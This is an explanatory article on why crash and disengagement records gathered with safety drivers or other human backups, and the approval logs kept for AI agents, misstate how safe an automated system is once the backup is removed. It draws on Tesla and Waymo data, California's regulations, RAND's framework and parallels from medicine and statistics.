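# Why Safety Records Made With a Human Backup Mislead Once the Backup Is Removed

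## What is a human backup, and what evidence does supervised operation produce?

A human backup is a person who watches an automated system and can stop or correct it before harm occurs. Developers of self-driving cars put one behind the wheel during road tests, and hospitals have a clinician check prescriptions drafted by software. Companies that run AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites) often make the agent wait for a person's approval before a consequential step. Operation is supervised when a person can intervene in time and unsupervised when no one can, even if remote staff can advise or help later. Many systems that act in the world start out supervised, and their record from that period tends to become part of the argument for removing the backup.

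Tesla's robotaxi service is an example. From January 2025, chief executive Elon Musk insisted that the service, due to open in Austin, Texas, that June, would have no safety drivers, the trained people who sit at the wheel of a test vehicle and can take over at any moment. Fortune (2025) reported that on the January earnings call he said public safety was the priority and cited figures Tesla had just published, showing one crash for every 5.94 million miles driven with its Autopilot system in use and one for every 1.08 million miles without it. Autopilot assists a driver, so all of the Autopilot miles were driven with a person at the wheel who was responsible for watching the road.

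When Tesla's robotaxi service opened, the company put monitors in the front passenger seat in Austin and safety drivers behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area (InsideEVs, 2026). Stumpf (2025), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Business Is Growing*, reported that by October the fleet had covered 250,000 miles in Texas and more than a million in California. Musk expected the Austin cars to run without safety drivers by the end of the year. In each new city, he proposed using a safety driver for "maybe 3 months" to look for local difficulties, then removing the driver. He also said that keeping someone in the car made sense for the time being, so he was not treating the mileage as enough by itself.

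*Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Tesla began offering rides without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026, in what its head of AI called "a few" of the cars. In December 2026 the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that total included both supervised and unsupervised driving.

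### Forms of backup, from fastest to slowest

The safety driver is the human backup who can step in most quickly. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for autonomous vehicles, describes the job in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). A test driver must monitor the surrounding traffic, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the software reacts to what is on the road, and must be able to take over the driving immediately. A private owner who uses Autopilot has much the same duty without the training.

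A safety monitor is an employee inside the vehicle, sometimes in the passenger seat, who can stop it but may lack full driving controls. The monitor sees danger about as soon as a driver would but may have fewer ways to respond. A monitor with only a stop control cannot swerve or speed up, and stopping is the wrong response on a railway crossing or when a truck is following too closely.

Remote driving moves the person out of the vehicle. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, describes a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote driver can in principle do whatever a safety driver can, but the data link delays their actions and they see only what the sensors show. Whether they can prevent a collision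 depends largely on whether they are already watching the car. A remote driver who joins after the car signals for help must first work out what is happening, and by then it is too late to prevent a collision.

Remote assistance is slower still, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. The assistant supplies information or a new goal, such as which way to go around a blocked lane. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains that this saves the operator from sending someone out to free a stuck car. The British standards body's definition excludes driving and "any immediate safety critical interventions" (BSI, 2023). California requires that remote assistants be able to immobilize a vehicle, but on the time scale of a telephone call. Its new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency responders, and a car moving at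 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in that time. A car with only remote assistance and nobody inside who can stop it is therefore operating unsupervised.

The usual form of backup for AI agents is step-by-step approval. The agent must get a person's consent before each consequential action, such as deleting files or sending an email, and it waits for the answer. This kind of backup does not fit on this scale of reaction times, because a slow reply only delays the work, whereas a slow safety driver may fail to prevent a death. But approval protects only against actions the agent has to ask about, and once the person approves an action, it goes ahead.

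### Driver assistance and automated driving

The role of a person in the car also depends on what the engineers designed the car to do. The common terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards organization. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

One dividing line on SAE's scale of driving automation falls between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system is driver assistance. It can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human must stay engaged throughout, and SAE regards that human as the driver. SAE's chart, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), includes the statement "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, and regulators call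 it an automated driving system.

The other boundary, between Levels 3 and 4, is largely about fallback, or who responds when something goes wrong, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). A Level 3 system that breaks down, or leaves the conditions it can handle, hands control back to a driver after some warning. A Level 4 system never hands control back in this way. It must deal with the problem itself within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself), if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the state's new rules, describes that condition as a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

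Fortune classed the self-driving features Tesla was selling before the Austin launch as Level 2, and judged that a service with no safety drivers implied a leap to Level 4. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 car must be able to reach safety by itself, whereas a Level 2 car can rely on its driver.

A driving automation level describes the finished design, even if a person supervises the prototype. US federal rules count a prototype as an automated driving system if its maker intends it to become one, with or without a safety operator on board. So a Level 4 prototype on a test drive may have a person ready to perform the fallback that the finished product will have to perform alone.

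### What gets recorded, and by whom

| Record | What one entry means | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Distance driven with the system in control | The company; the California DMV |
| Disengagements | A switch from automated to human driving, started by the system or the safety driver | The company; the California DMV until its 2026 rules |
| Crashes | A physical impact that the vehicle had or contributed to | The company; federal and state regulators |
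| Near misses | A dangerous moment that ended without contact | The company; the California DMV receives some hard-braking data |
| Approvals and refusals | A person's answer to an AI agent's request to act | The company that runs the agent |

The main national source on crashes is an order first issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators as of May 2026 and covers both Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems.

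A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The crash must therefore be reported even if a safety driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact. A rejected attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement.

The company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must also report minor crashes monthly for these systems, but not for Level 2 systems. The monthly requirement covers crashes with more than $1,000 in property damage, and those with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something else.

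NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on Level 2 systems. It publishes the reports monthly, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the written account, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. The Level 2 reports are also less complete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page explains that most of these cars belong to private owners, many record and transmit little data, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash.

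The order does not require companies to report near misses or mileage, which anyone judging a supervised fleet would want. It counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, so when a safety driver brakes in time, the data contain no entry. Without mileage, the federal data give the number of crashes but not the crash rate. Members of the public and industry groups proposed changes to the order in spring 2026. NHTSA kept it unchanged, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that near-miss reports would add to the burden on industry and that mileage would change the focus of the programme. The agency treats the order as an early warning of defects and can demand mileage when it opens an investigation. It also plans to write the order into regulation.

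California's rules, adopted in April 2026, require more. Companies must report vehicle miles as well as crashes, and every time a test driver took over because the system had failed. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared sustained for half a second. These reports are probably the closest thing to a public record of near misses, though a hard stop may be a good response to someone else's mistake. For driverless vehicles only, companies must also report stops in a traffic lane where the car cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.

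For AI agents, the comparable evidence is in the logs kept by whoever runs them. An approval is like an uneventful mile of driving, because the person saw no reason to step in. A refusal is an intervention, like a safety driver's disengagement, and both prevent what the system would have done next.

### California's permit ladder

In California, a company's record from supervised testing now counts legally toward its next permit. The legislature authorized autonomous testing on public roads in 2012. The DMV's rules for testing with a driver followed in 2014, and its rules for driverless vehicles in 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must now go through the permit stages in order, which the state had not previously required.

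The sequence begins with a drivered testing permit, which requires a test driver in the driver's seat. The California DMV regulations define that seat as a position, sitting or standing, from which a person can drive, so a monitor in the passenger seat without driving controls would not qualify. A driverless testing permit then lets the company test with no one in the driver's seat. At this stage it may carry members of the public but may not charge them. The last stage is commercial deployment, and robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements.

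To advance, a manufacturer needs a minimum number of test miles at each permit stage and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV asks for a description of how the evidence supports the argument, but does not require all of the evidence. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must also find that the company has tested enough to satisfy it that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has wide discretion over how much a given record proves. A company that changes the level of automation, or even the days on which its vehicles run, needs a modified permit, which brings further mileage and documentation requirements.

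The DMV may now also order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its vehicles under certain conditions. It had earlier revoked the developer Pony.ai's permit after a crash in October 2021, then restored it the following year on condition that a safety driver be present.

By June 2026, according to the California State Assembly paper, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, but only six had permits to test without one and three to deploy without one. In the year to November 2025, permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, nearly half of them driverless. California did not let heavy trucks into the permit program until April, and they have only just started testing. Dnistran, in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*, reported in August that two companies had permits to test them with a safety driver behind the wheel.

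## What does a crash rate measured under human supervision actually measure?

A supervised fleet's crash rate measures how often the automated system makes a dangerous mistake that the human backup also fails to correct, plus any crashes the backup causes. Some simple algebra shows how far this can be from the crash rate of the system alone. It uses four quantities:

- h is the number of situations per million miles that the system would turn into crashes if nobody stepped in.
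- q is the catch rate, the share of those situations that the backup corrects in time.
- b is the number of crashes per million miles that the backup's own takeovers cause.
- n is the number of crashes per million miles from failures that arise only when no human is present, such as a stalled car with nobody on board to move it out of traffic.

The two crash rates are then:

supervised rate = h(1 − q) + b

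unsupervised rate = h + n

A safety driver prevents a share q of the potential crashes, which arise at rate h, but adds other crashes at rate b. The supervised crash rate is therefore h(1 − q) + b. Without the driver, all the potential crashes happen, the crashes in b stop, and new ones begin at rate n. The unsupervised rate is then h + n, which is higher than the supervised rate by hq + n − b. A crash log from supervised testing gives only the supervised total, so nobody can work out the separate terms from it.

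### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two companies each test a system with safety drivers who never cause a crash (b = 0), and that no new failures appear when the drivers leave (n = 0).

| Per million miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes if nobody steps in (h) | 10 | 1 |
| Catch rate (q) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Crashes the driver prevents (hq) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Crashes with a driver, h(1 − q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
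| Crashes without a driver | 10 | 1 |

The supervised records are identical, but System A is ten times as dangerous as the other system when it drives alone. Its drivers might catch more mistakes because they are better trained or more alert, or because its mistakes are easier to catch. The catch rate therefore depends on the system as well as the driver. A car that drifts slowly toward the edge of its lane gives the driver several seconds to react, while one that suddenly turns across traffic may give none. A safety driver can seldom do anything about another car that runs into the back of theirs.

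More supervised miles would not distinguish the two systems. Each company would expect about 50 crashes after 100 million miles and about 500 after a billion. The extra driving would give a more precise estimate of h(1 − q), which is 0.5 for both, but would not reveal h or q separately.

When b and n are zero, the unsupervised rate equals the supervised rate divided by (1 − q). A supervised rate of 0.5 crashes per million miles then implies 5 without a driver if the catch rate is 90 percent, and 50 if it is 99 percent. So the better the safety drivers are, the more precisely an analyst must know the catch rate to infer the system's own crash rate from the supervised one.

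The Autopilot figures that Musk cited have this problem. They come to about 0.17 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 0.93 without it. Suppose b and n were zero and the two sets of miles were otherwise comparable. If drivers caught more than about 82 percent of Autopilot's potential crashes, Autopilot alone would have crashed more often than people driving without it. At a catch rate of 95 percent, Autopilot alone would have crashed about 3.4 times per million miles. The comparison does not include a catch rate, so it cannot show whether Autopilot alone would have crashed more or less often than people driving without it.

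### Why counting interventions is not enough

The interventions supply the missing information if we can tell which ones prevented a crash. System A's drivers prevent 9.5 crashes per million miles, and System B's prevent 0.5. Adding the crashes that did happen gives 10 for System A and 1 for System B, which are the correct values of h.

But safety drivers also take over when no crash was coming, perhaps because a lane is closed or a cyclist looks nervous. Suppose System A would crash ten times as often as System B without a safety driver. System A's company tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to take over, and they do so 40 times per million miles. System B's company tells its drivers to take no chances, and they take over 400 times per million miles. System A then looks ten times better on the raw count of takeovers.

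The interventions that prevent a crash can be a tiny share of the total. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what Waymo's cars would have done after each disengagement and found no contact in more than 99.9 percent of cases. They also acknowledged that an event may end differently with an operator on board than in driverless mode.

### When supervision makes a system look worse

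A supervised record can also overstate the danger. If b is larger than hq + n, the safety driver causes more crashes than their presence prevents. A driver might brake hard for a plastic bag that the software had correctly ignored, and be hit from behind. Or a driver might swerve away from a hazard into a vehicle that the sensors were tracking but the driver had not noticed. If h is 1, q is 0.5, b is 0.8 and n is zero, the supervised rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles and the unsupervised rate is 1.

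This is more likely with a very good system, because there are few crashes for the driver to prevent. If a system would never crash alone, its supervised crash rate would be exactly b, and the safety driver would have caused all of those crashes. A needless takeover that ends safely doesn't change the crash rate but adds to the intervention count, so a fleet with nervous drivers can look unreliable on that measure.

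The record can overstate the crash rate by no more than the crashes it contains, and an investigator can examine those and set aside any that the driver caused. There is no such limit on how far it can understate the rate, because the crashes that drivers prevented are not in the record. For System A, these outnumber the recorded crashes by 19 to 1.

### RAND's framework

Uber's self-driving division asked the research organization RAND for a way to measure safety that the public could discuss. In the resulting report, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) sort evidence partly by setting: computer simulation, closed test tracks, public roads with a safety driver (on board or remote), and public roads without one. On public roads with a safety driver, they write, "a human mediates risk (albeit imperfectly)", and this ends when the driver is removed.

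The RAND team also divides a vehicle's life into development, demonstration and deployment. Demonstration is the team's own proposal, a period in which a company would keep its system fairly stable and show outsiders how safely it performs. The same measure can mean different things at different points. For example, a count of crashes that cause at least $5,000 of damage is based on hypothetical damage in simulation. On public roads during development, the damage is real, but conclusions about the vehicle's abilities are "caveated by the presence of a safety driver". The team nevertheless suggests that this count might have high validity during development, the same rating it gives the count after deployment.

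In the framework, crashes are a lagging measure, meaning one that records actual harm. Leading measures are more frequent events that may predict harm, such as traffic violations, poor handling of hazards and disengagements. *The New AV Challenge* (2018), RAND's short summary of the work, calls disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers differ in how averse they are to risk and companies give them different instructions.

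The RAND team would count disengagements in demonstration, because the driver may have prevented a crash or a traffic violation that would otherwise appear in the results. They would not count them in development. At that stage, they argue, the public needs to know only that a crash did not happen, and whether the software or the driver prevented it is the developer's business.

This makes sense because the two stages involve different questions. During development, the public wants to know whether the testing endangers anyone, and the supervised crash rate is the right measure of that because the driver is in the car. In demonstration, the question is whether the system is ready to operate alone, so it matters a great deal whether the system or the driver prevented a crash. The common mistake is to use the supervised crash rate to answer the second question too.

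### What extrapolation assumes

Even a company that knew h exactly for its test fleet would have to assume, among other things, that the software stays the same to predict what happens after the drivers leave. Developers may update it often, even daily, and each update can change h. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that if analysts restart the count at every update, they never accumulate enough miles for a reliable rate, but if they combine all the miles, they get an average across versions, most of which are no longer in use.

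Their compromise is a moving average in which older results gradually lose influence:

Aₙ = W × Dₙ + (1 − W) × Aₙ₋₁

Here Dₙ is the result for the latest period, Aₙ₋₁ is the previous average and W is the weight on the latest period. If W is 0.6 and each period is a month, the latest month counts for 60 percent, the month before for 24 percent and the one before that for just under 10 percent. Giving recent months more weight helps the average follow a system that keeps changing. But if the company uses crash rates recorded under supervision, the average still describes the system with a human supervising it.

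Extrapolation also assumes that roads and traffic stay the same. The RAND team points out that three miles of rural road at midnight carry a different risk from three miles of dense city at rush hour. A company chooses where and when it tests, and if it later sends driverless cars to busier streets, h will probably rise. A test fleet may also never meet a hazard that turns up once in 10 million miles, while a large commercial fleet will meet it regularly.

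The catch rate may change too. A halved supervised crash rate means the system has become twice as safe only if drivers are catching the same share of its mistakes as before. The RAND team notes that as a system improves, drivers have less to do and may lose skill or become distracted. Suppose h falls from 10 to 5 while the catch rate slips from 95 to 90 percent. The supervised rate is 0.5 in both cases, so the improvement doesn't appear in the crash record. Conversely, better driver training could raise the catch rate and halve the supervised crash rate without any change in the software.

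### The treatment paradox in medicine

Medical researchers face a version of this problem, called the treatment paradox, when they test tools that predict illness. Doctors treat patients who have a warning sign that strongly predicts harm. When the treatment works, fewer of those patients come to harm, and the sign looks like a weaker predictor than it is.

*The treatment paradox*, a reference page on predicting birth outcomes, describes a statistical model for predicting which women would suffer complications from pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The model did not identify high blood pressure as a predictor, probably because women with high blood pressure tend to receive drugs or an early delivery, which prevent the complications. A doctor who used the model to decide who could safely go without treatment might overlook the women who needed it most.

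The doctor corresponds to the safety driver in this comparison, and the patient's risk without treatment corresponds to h. A model built from treated patients will tend to underestimate the risk of going untreated, just as a supervised crash rate tends to underestimate the risk of driving without a backup. But a model that correctly predicts untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk when it is tested on patients who received treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that this bias grows as a tool becomes better at prompting treatment that works.

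Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues tested possible corrections on simulated patients in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017). In their main scenario, half the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the bad outcome, and those at higher risk were more likely to get it. The simplest correction, dropping the treated patients from the analysis, gave the right answer only when treatment was random. When doctors chose whom to treat, the remaining patients were mostly low-risk. The equivalent in road testing would be to discard every stretch on which the safety driver took over, which would leave the easy driving.

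A more sophisticated correction also drops the treated patients, but gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble them. It worked when treatment depended moderately on risk. It failed when some kinds of patient always received treatment, or when doctors acted on an important sign missing from the data. Road testing is likely to have both problems. A good safety driver steps in almost every time a car heads for a pedestrian, so very few cases without intervention are left to weight. The driver may also react to something the car does not record, such as the look on a pedestrian's face.

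An experiment could avoid these difficulties. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding a tool's output for randomly chosen patients, which gives an accurate measure of the tool's performance but may put those patients at risk. The equivalent on the road would be telling safety drivers at random not to intervene, which would be indefensible wherever a crash could hurt someone.

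### The selective labels problem in statistics

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named a closely related difficulty in statistics. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. An algorithm that would have released some of the jailed defendants is therefore hard to evaluate, because nobody knows whether they would have returned.

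*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit. The judge made the final decision in every case. The researchers could measure exactly how much the recommendations changed the rate of mistaken decisions, but they could set only upper and lower limits on how the algorithm deciding alone would compare with the judge.

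In a commentary on the work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that in the simplest case the distance between those limits is proportional to the share of cases in which the human refused and the algorithm would have approved. At one limit, all of those approvals would have ended badly, and at the other, none would. Of the 943 Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, 89 were of this kind, which was few enough for a useful comparison. The researchers concluded that the algorithm alone would have misjudged more defendants than the judge did, both on who would miss a court date and on who would commit a new violent crime.

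The same reasoning gives limits for a supervised fleet, but they are usually too wide to be useful. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 crashes and 200 interventions per million miles, and b and n are again zero. The unsupervised rate is then 0.5 crashes per million miles if none of the interventions prevented a crash, and 200.5 if all of them did. In Dane County, the unknown cases were less than a tenth of the total, but in a supervised fleet they can outnumber the crashes by hundreds to one.

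Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues narrow such limits by using differences in leniency between judges. A more lenient judge releases more people, so more outcomes can be observed. Safety drivers similarly differ in how long they wait before taking over. Those who wait longest reveal the most about the software, but other road users bear the risk while they wait.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which an exact answer is possible. The recorded data must account for the human's choices well enough that, among similar cases, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. The human must also have some chance of choosing either way in every kind of case. If the human acted on information the algorithm never received, the paper offers only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of scoring mistakes.

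## Why are disengagement reports a poor guide to safety?

A crash record from supervised testing omits the crashes that the safety driver prevented. California's disengagement reports listed occasions when the driver took over, but they were a poor guide to safety. The number of takeovers a company reported depended on how cautious its drivers were, which roads it used and which takeovers it decided to count, as well as on how safe its software was. The state collected the reports for more than a decade and abolished them in April 2026.

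### What California required

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement when they detected a failure of the technology or when the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The annual report covered December to November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. The company also reported how many miles each vehicle drove autonomously each month.

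The press ranked companies by the miles they drove per disengagement. Niedermeyer (2018), in *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up*, described the contest over the 2017 figures. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported one disengagement about every 5,600 miles. Cruise, a division of General Motors, reported one about every 1,270 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had predicted that his company would be "in the number one spot" by the end of the year.

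The California DMV never endorsed using the reports to rank companies. When it released the last set, covering more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, it noted that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies did not have to include simulation, private roads or testing in other states. The reports also left out driving under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature service could be missing from the figures.

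Some supporters of automated driving opposed California's disengagement reporting requirement from early on as "garbage in, garbage out", according to the R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted but shouldn't sacrifice innovation*. The California DMV eventually agreed with much of this criticism, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because drivers often take over for routine or precautionary reasons. It also accepted companies' argument that disengagements were less closely connected to safety than the other measures under discussion.

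In its explanation, the DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. It is not surprising, then, that companies also differed on what the rule covered.

### What researchers found in the data

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) studied the first disengagement reports, which covered 460,097 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. Google drove 92 percent of those miles. The average rate was about 1.1 disengagements per thousand miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. Dividing each company's total disengagements by its total miles gives about 0.8 and 590, but Mercedes-Benz's rate is still more than 700 times Google's. Tesla reported no disengagements and supplied no other data.

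*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) covered 144 vehicles from 12 companies, which together drove 1,116,605 miles and reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The researchers attributed 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine learning systems that interpret the surroundings and plan the car's movements. The typical disengagement rate differed about 100-fold between companies.

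The figures they collected for the year to November 2016 produce this ranking:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 123 | 5,170 |
| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 29 | 141 |
| Cruise | 9,730 | 149 | 65 |
| Delphi | 3,090 | 167 | 19 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 983 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

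BMW ranks second, but it drove only 638 miles and had one disengagement. A second would have halved its score. Bosch ranks last, but it classed all its disengagements as planned tests, as did Cruise. Banerjee and colleagues concluded from the reports that the companies had planned the tests but the disengagements during them had happened naturally. If Bosch was instead deliberately causing faults, its rank has little to do with how its cars would normally drive.

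Both research teams also compared the test cars' crashes with those of ordinary drivers, and the results show how uncertain such figures are. Dixit and colleagues calculated one crash per 47,148 miles for Google's test cars and one per 2.07 million miles for conventional cars in California. But companies had to report every test-car collision on any road, while the conventional figure covered only certain major roads. Other drivers were at fault in all but one of the 12 crashes Dixit and colleagues listed.

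Banerjee and colleagues estimated that the test cars were 15 to 4,000 times as likely to crash as human-driven ones. The highest figure, for Cruise, depends on the disengagement data. Because the DMV had removed details that identified individual cars, the researchers estimated Cruise's crash rate by dividing the disengagement rate of its typical car by the company's number of disengagements per crash. Dividing Cruise's 14 crashes by its 10,015 miles instead gives a rate about 700 times the human rate they used.

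There is also no fixed number of disengagements per crash. Banerjee and colleagues found 127 per crash. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* summarizes a later study by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California's testing program, or about 1,290 per crash. The two studies may have selected events differently, but their ratios differ about tenfold, so nobody can safely convert a count of disengagements into an expected number of crashes.

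The reports also included some driver reaction times, which averaged 0.83 seconds in the first study and 0.85 in the second. These times start when the car alerted the driver, so they do not measure how long drivers take to notice a mistake the car has missed. The data quality was also uneven. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspected was an error.

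### Why the counts are hard to compare

The algebra of supervised crash rates can be extended to disengagements. As before, h is the number of potential crashes per million miles and q is the catch rate. Let f be the number of takeovers per million miles when no crash was coming, and r the share of all takeovers that the company reports. Then, roughly:

reported disengagement rate = r(hq + f)

Only h measures how dangerous the system would be alone, but the reported rate can fall when any of the four quantities falls.

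**Companies decide what counts.** The old rule left each company to judge whether a failure had occurred or whether safety had required a takeover, and those judgments affect r. In November 2017, journalists riding in Cruise cars saw one stop behind a taco truck and another behind a bus, each partly blocking the lane. Both cars stayed there until the safety driver steered around the obstacle. Analysts from Morgan Stanley described two similar episodes two days later. Niedermeyer found that none of the four appeared in Cruise's report, apparently because the drivers took over while the software was still planning a response. Cruise's reported distance between disengagements rose from 65 miles to 1,270 within a year, and the reports do not show how much of that increase came from better software.

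Companies can filter which takeovers they report. Google, for example, told its test drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary, even for comfort, but reported only the takeovers it later judged necessary for safety. It reported 69 in the first reporting period, and its simulations suggested that 13 of these would have ended in a collision without the takeover. This filtering is a sensible way to find dangerous events, but the public could not see how many takeovers Google had left out or compare its judgment with that of other companies.

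Some drivers are more cautious than others, and a cautious driver raises f and may also raise q. Volkswagen reported 260 disengagements in 14,946 miles, all started by the system. At Mercedes-Benz, drivers started 53 percent of disengagements. Volkswagen's drivers may never have seen a reason to step in, or the company may not have reported it when they did.

A driver's caution may also depend on how often the car has recently disengaged. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of disengagements started by the system and those started by the driver. They took this to mean that drivers who had seen the system disengage more often trusted it less and took over sooner. That is plausible, but only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both kinds, and Mercedes-Benz had far higher rates overall. That difference could produce much of the correlation without any change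 in trust.

**Some routes are harder.** Suppose a car needs a takeover every 200 miles in a city centre and every 5,000 miles on a freeway. A company that splits its test miles evenly between the two will average about 385 miles per disengagement. With identical software, a company that drives only a tenth of its miles in the city will average about 1,470. California required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so readers could not routinely correct for the difference. A company could also do its hardest testing in another state. Merkel (2018) noted in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* that Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports.

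**A public ranking rewards companies for intervening less.** Suppose a company's software would crash 10 times per million miles without a backup (h = 10). Its drivers prevent 95% of those crashes (q = 0.95) and also take over needlessly 190.5 times (f = 190.5). The company therefore reports 200 takeovers per million miles, and 0.5 crashes still happen. It then tells its drivers to take over only when they are sure they need to. Needless takeovers fall to 41 and the catch rate falls to 90%, so the drivers take over only 50 times. The company's score improves fourfold although its software is no better, and its supervised crash rate doubles to 1 per million miles.

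Merkel, who favoured using disengagement data, warned that if regulators set a threshold for disengagements, companies might tell drivers not to disengage in marginal situations. These studies contain no evidence that a company gave such an instruction.

### Can a falling trend show that a system is safe?

A company might answer that comparisons with its rivals do not matter, because its own disengagement rate is falling and will soon be low enough. Merkel made the statistical case for this approach, arguing that crashes are too rare to reveal progress quickly, whereas disengagements are common. He also thought it plausible that the disengagement rate would track the number of crashes the system would have had without its driver.

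He borrowed a method that software engineers use to forecast failures as they find and fix faults. In the version that worked best, the failure rate after k failures is:

rate = λ₀e^(−θk)

After m miles of testing, the expected disengagement rate is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θm), where λ₀ is the starting rate and θ measures how much each repair helps. If θ is 0.01, each failure leads to a repair that lowers the rate by about 1 percent. At that value, a car that starts with one disengagement per thousand miles would need 900,000 miles of testing to reach a tenth of its starting rate and 9.9 million miles to reach a hundredth. The early gains take fewer miles because the most common faults turn up first.

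Merkel fitted the model to reports from Waymo and Cruise. To test its forecasts, he used only the first two-thirds of each company's months and compared the predictions with the rest. The model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but he judged both forecasts broadly consistent with what had happened. The test shows that the method can forecast disengagements, but not that disengagements track danger. Merkel cited earlier work in which crash rates had not fallen over years of testing. He suggested that other drivers cause many of those crashes, and that safety drivers had probably prevented others.

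In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) made similar forecasts from 51 months of Waymo's data, with good results. But they argued against using such forecasts to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough.

One argument against relying on disengagement reports is that the data contain two kinds of error. A false positive is a takeover made when there was no danger, for example because the ride was uncomfortable or the driver doubted that the car could handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern. A false negative is a dangerous situation that neither the car nor the driver recognized and that ended harmlessly by luck. False positives make a system look worse than it is and false negatives make it look better, so the two would cancel out only by coincidence.

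Zhao and colleagues point out that these errors change as the software improves, because drivers may become less alert, as the RAND team also warned. Disengagements could then fall faster than the danger does, whereas steady errors would at least preserve the direction of the trend.

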